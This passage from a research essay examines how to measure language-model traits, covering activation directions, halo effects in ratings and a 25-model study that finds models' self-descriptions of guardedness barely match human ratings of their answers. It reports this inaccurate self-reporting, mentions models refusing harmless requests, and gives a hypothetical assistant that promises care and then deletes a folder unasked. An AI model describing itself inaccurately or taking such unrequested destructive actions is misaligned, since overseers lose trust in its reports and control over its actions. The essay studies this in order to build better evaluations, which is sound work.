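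Four-term sets could also show whether a model represents evaluation along one direction or several. Each set yields its own evaluation direction, and a researcher could compare the directions from sets on different topics, such as caution, disclosure and spending. If the cosines between them were close to the highest that the sample sizes allow, a single goodness direction would be a fair approximation, and the researcher could subtract it from the directions for traits that have no balanced set. If the cosines were low, subtracting any one evaluation direction would leave much of the evaluation behind.

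### Comparing one model with another

Activations from different models are not directly comparable. The models may use lists of different lengths, and even where the lengths match, the hundredth number in one has no connection with the hundredth in another. A researcher can, however, measure where each model's ordinary answers lie relative to its own answers under the four instructions:

position = 2 × (a − m) · D / |D|²

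Here a is the average for ordinary answers, m is the average of the four instruction averages and D is the description direction. A position of 1 means the model's ordinary answers are as restrained as the average of its cautious and timid answers, and −1 means they are as unrestrained as the average of its bold and rash ones.

Suppose two models both have the four averages in the earlier table. One model's ordinary answers are at (0.4, 2, 0) and the other's are at (−0.4, 2, 0), so they sound equally good but the first is more restrained. With the description direction D, their positions are 0.4 and −0.4. With the usual cautious–rash direction in place of D, and m halfway between "cautious" and "rash", their positions are 0.88 and 0.72. Evaluation makes both models look very cautious on the usual direction and hides most of the difference between them.

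Controlling for desirability shrinks the differences between models when some give more favourable answers than others, but it can enlarge them when the models' answers are equally favourable.

Lu and colleagues' results hint at such differences. The traits closest to each model's ordinary answers included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama. The descriptions differ, and nearly all of them are flattering. But they come from ordinary contrasts, so they cannot show how far apart the models would be on balanced contrasts.

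The position measure also has a weakness, because its unit depends on how strongly each model reacts to the instructions. A model that exaggerates when told to be timid or rash has a wider scale, so its ordinary answers score closer to zero. Judges would have to confirm that the instructions produce similar amounts of restraint in every model.

Activations also reflect how an answer sounds more than what its author would do. Geng and colleagues projected the dialogue of 256 other fictional characters onto their trait directions. For most characters, the profile agreed moderately with people's ratings (the median correlation over all the scales was .33). The method failed for characters whose way of speaking is misleading. Little John, whom people rate as a warm companion, came out as cold because he speaks bluntly.

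## Ratings of what models do

A model's behavior can show whether its self-description is accurate. If a model calls itself cautious, a researcher can give it 50 tasks that involve deleting files and count how often it asks first. The count doesn't depend on how the model describes itself or how pleasant it sounds. Most traits are harder to count, so researchers usually ask people or other language models to rate the model's answers. These ratings can again mix evaluation with description, because a judge who likes an answer may rate it higher on every good trait.

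### Why ratings of different traits correlate

In what psychologists call a halo effect, a judge who enjoys a friendly, neatly formatted reply may rate it as more careful, honest and helpful than an equally accurate reply in a plain style.

Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, set out the possible reasons why ratings of different traits correlate. The traits may really be connected, because they share a cause or one leads to the other. The words may overlap in meaning, as "punctual" and "reliable" do if judges base both ratings on how late someone arrives. The judge's attitude to the person or tendency to agree with any statement may also affect both ratings.

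If attitude is the only link between two ratings, the correlation is a simple product:

correlation = w₁ × w₂

Here w is how strongly ratings on a trait depend on whether the judge likes the person. Leising and colleagues equate w with the trait's desirability. If w is .6 for "careful" and .5 for "honest", liking alone produces a correlation of .30 between ratings of the two traits, even if careful answers are no more honest than others.

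A judge's scores on different traits can correlate without a halo, because good work is often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measures how much a judge's scores on different traits of an essay still correlate after a statistical model has accounted for the essay's quality. For model judges, the median leftover correlation was .19 on one set of essays and .37 on another. For the two trained human raters, it was .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second. An earlier comparison had suggested that models were more prone to halo than people, but the models had not yet scored the essays on the same traits as the people. Model judges may therefore be no more prone to halo than people, at least for essays.

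### Self-descriptions and 2,500 answers

Juan Manuel Contreras compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their answers in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 300 self-report items concern things assistants do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers, so a poor match with behaviour can't be due to questions about human activities such as parties or laundry. Contreras also avoided wording such as "unnecessarily", because models deny doing anything unnecessarily, but nobody rated how desirable the finished items were.

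Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 agree–disagree items produced five scales, which keep 100 of the items. Contreras wrote one statement for judges to match each scale:

| Scale | What a high rating means |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The answer fits the user's situation instead of being generic |
| Deference | The answer defers to the user instead of offering a judgement |
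| Guardedness | The answer holds back from fully engaging with the request |
| Boldness | The answer is original instead of conventional |
| Verbosity | The answer gives more information than the user asked for |

The models then answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, for a total of 2,500 answers. In one prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive steak. Another asks for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence, and a third asks how crocodiles differ from alligators. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the answers except those from their own developers' models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the answers, giving 906 ratings.

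The table shows how the average scores of the 25 models correlate. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings, estimated from how well random halves of them agree.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
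| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

Models' self-descriptions barely correlated with people's ratings of them, averaging .09 (95 per cent interval −.07 to .18). Unreliable ratings lower any correlation, but not enough to explain this result. For guardedness, a perfect self-report could still have correlated at .78 with people's ratings, but the actual correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

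Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of the highest value the reliabilities allow, but the interval runs from −.18 to .70. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as by far the least verbose model and also received the lowest human rating. When Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation varied between .20 and .47. Self-reported verbosity had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (.12).

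### Did the judges rate behaviour?

The average correlation of .51 between people and model judges is good evidence that the ratings contain information about the answers. It doesn't show what that information is, since both groups could like the same style and let that affect every rating.

The human ratings show some sign of this. In the scores Contreras published for each model, people's ratings of responsiveness and guardedness correlate at about −.75. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, the ratings' reliabilities would limit the size of the correlation to about √(.47 × .62), or .54. The reliabilities are only estimates, but the errors were probably correlated, because the same people rated the same answers for both traits. Someone who disliked an answer might call it both generic and held back. Alternatively, some models' answers in the subset may have happened to be worse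 than usual on both traits. The two statements also overlap in meaning, because an answer that holds back has less chance to address the user's situation.

Word count, an objective measure of verbosity, correlated .87 with the model judges' ratings and .44 with people's. The model judges seem to have rated mostly length, although the statement was about information beyond what the user requested, which can be present in a short answer and absent from a long one.

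On Responsiveness, the broad "good assistant" scale, self-reports matched the model judges' ratings (.53) better than people's (.18). The unreliability of the human ratings explains part of this gap, but correcting for it raises .18 only to .26. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the match with the model judges. Contreras suggests that training may have given the models and the judges a similar standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model could then describe itself by the same standard the judges use to rate its answers, and its self-reports would agree with their ratings even where people saw no connection.

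This is a plausible danger for anyone who uses one language model to check another, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between .53 and .18 has a p-value of .042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five scales. Contreras also checked whether a single shared trait could explain all three correlations. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

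### Is caution more value-laden than verbosity?

People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings of it had the lowest correlation with the models' self-reports. Contreras hypothesizes that post-training teaches models that caution is more of a virtue than elaboration, so they describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave.

Research on people makes this idea plausible. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, while others are more accurate on highly evaluative traits. If so, self-ratings and ratings by others should agree best on traits that are easy to observe and fairly neutral. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that self-ratings on evaluative traits such as intelligence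 were almost unrelated to reality. Some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so general conceit was not the cause. Close friends and relatives gave very positive ratings, but still rated the smarter people higher.

Verbosity fits this pattern because it is easy to observe and perhaps fairly neutral. Guardedness also fits if caution is easy to observe but strongly evaluative. Unlike people, who can draw on memories of what they have done, these models answered each item in a new conversation with no record of their earlier answers. That could weaken their self-knowledge on every trait, evaluative or not.

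The published scores allow a rough test of the hypothesis. If all models described themselves as equally careful, their guardedness scores should be close together, but they range from 2.77 to 4.67 on the five-point scale. The standard deviation, calculated back from the standardised scores, is about 0.5 for both guardedness and verbosity, so the models differ about as much on one as on the other. They do tend to call themselves guarded, with an average of about 4.0 for guardedness and 3.6 for verbosity.

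Deference looks more like a trait on which all models give the approved answer. Every model scored below 2, and a low score means agreeing with 26 statements, many of them flattering, such as "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information."

A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible. In the formula rating = t + b × d, models may differ in b, the lean towards approved answers, so that their guardedness scores vary with that lean instead of with behaviour. Developers may also disagree about d, how desirable the trait is. One may train a model to treat caution as a virtue, while another trains it to see refusing harmless requests as a fault. Some models would then overstate their guardedness and others would understate it, as people do.

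Agreement bias is one of at least two other explanations for the guardedness result. Contreras wrote about half of the items in reverse, but the items that survived selection all count in the same direction within each scale, so a model that agrees with everything gets high scores for guardedness, boldness and verbosity and low scores for responsiveness and deference. The correlations between the models' scores have the signs that agreement bias predicts: −.63 for responsiveness and boldness, −.64 for deference and guardedness, and .43 for responsiveness and deference. In people's ratings, responsiveness and boldness correlate at about +.49. Agreement bias may therefore account for much of the gap between self-report and behaviour, though it should affect verbosity as well as guardedness.

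The second explanation is that the self-report items and the rating statement describe different behaviour. Many of the guardedness items are about refusing risky or ambiguous requests, but a rater who says that an answer about crocodiles "held back" probably means that it was brief. On the four prompts designed to invite caution, self-reports and people's ratings correlated at .35, which is consistent with this explanation. But the interval runs from −.05 to .62, and each model had only six to nine ratings on average for these prompts.

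The correlation for guardedness was positive in an earlier version of the analysis, until Contreras corrected an error that had combined items scored in opposite directions. It is now −.14, compared with .40 for verbosity, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Contreras did not vary the desirability of the items, so the claim that caution is more value-laden is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require two versions of the guardedness scale that describe the same behaviour, one in flattering terms and one in neutral terms. If desirability hides real differences in caution, self-reports on the neutral version should match people's ratings better. Neutral and flattering versions of a verbosity scale would test whether the same happens with another trait. A larger sample of models would also help, because Contreras estimates that about 50 are needed to detect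 a true correlation of .40 reliably.

### A balanced form for judges

The judges in this study saw either a statement or its reverse, chosen at random. For guardedness, the two statements were that the answer "held back" and that it "fully engaged". But "fully engaged" is also the more flattering description, so a judge who likes an answer may rate it as less guarded whichever version they see.

The following form is a proposal with invented ratings, and no study cited here has tested it. Judges rate the same answer from 1 to 7 on how well each of four words describes it: careful, over-hesitant, decisive and reckless. Suppose a user asks whether a mole is dangerous. The assistant replies that it can't tell from a description, lists some warning signs and recommends seeing a doctor. One judge likes the answer and another is irritated by it:

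| Judge | Careful | Over-hesitant | Decisive | Reckless | D | E | Careful minus reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Dislikes the answer | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The judges seem to disagree about the assistant's caution when they rate it on an ordinary scale from "reckless" to "careful". Their D and E scores show that they agree about how much it held back (D) but disagree about how good that was (E).

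D removes the halo because the effects of liking cancel out. In the formula for liking, if w is .6 for the two compliments and −.6 for the two criticisms, the weight of liking in D is (.6 − .6 − .6 + .6) / 4, which is zero. Liking alone could then not produce a correlation between D scores for restraint and disclosure. To check the weights, researchers could also ask judges how much they liked the answer and correlate that with each of the four ratings. If the words are unbalanced, milder criticisms such as "hesitant" and "hasty" might work better, as they might in a self-report.

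When judges rate a model's answer, a high E may mean that the answer is good, whereas a high E in a model's ratings of itself could come from self-flattery. Leising and colleagues divide a judge's attitude into three parts: some judges are generous to everyone, some people are liked by everyone, and some judges like particular people. If many judges each rate answers from every model, averaging evens out differences in the judges' generosity and their individual preferences. This leaves their shared opinion of each model, which can reflect good answers or a popular style. Comparing E with the accuracy of the answers would help to distinguish the two.

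D also depends on the task, since holding back is sensible when a question can't be answered and annoying when it can. The test should include both kinds of question. Two models may have the same average D even if one holds back only on the unanswerable questions and the other holds back equally on both kinds. Judges should give the first model a higher E if they know which questions had answers.

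Researchers could then compare rated behaviour with self-reports on a matching four-term set. If the two D scores put the models in a similar order, self-reports contain information about restraint at equal desirability. If only the E scores match, models that describe themselves favourably also produce answers that judges like. Those models may be better assistants, or they may favour the same style as the judges. A judge could rate only one word per answer, so that the words influence each other's ratings less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly has model judges assess one criterion at a time. Even then, a judge who likes an answer can give it higher ratings on every favourable word.

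The form would need more human ratings than Contreras collected. The typical model had 37, which gave guardedness a reliability of .62. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model. The figure for D might be higher or lower. The ratings should cover many prompts so that a few unusual ones don't determine how the models rank.

When an assistant can act as well as write, judges also need a record of its actions. An assistant might say it will proceed carefully and then delete a folder without asking. A judge who read only the message could give the assistant a high D for restraint, and balancing the four words would not correct the mistake.
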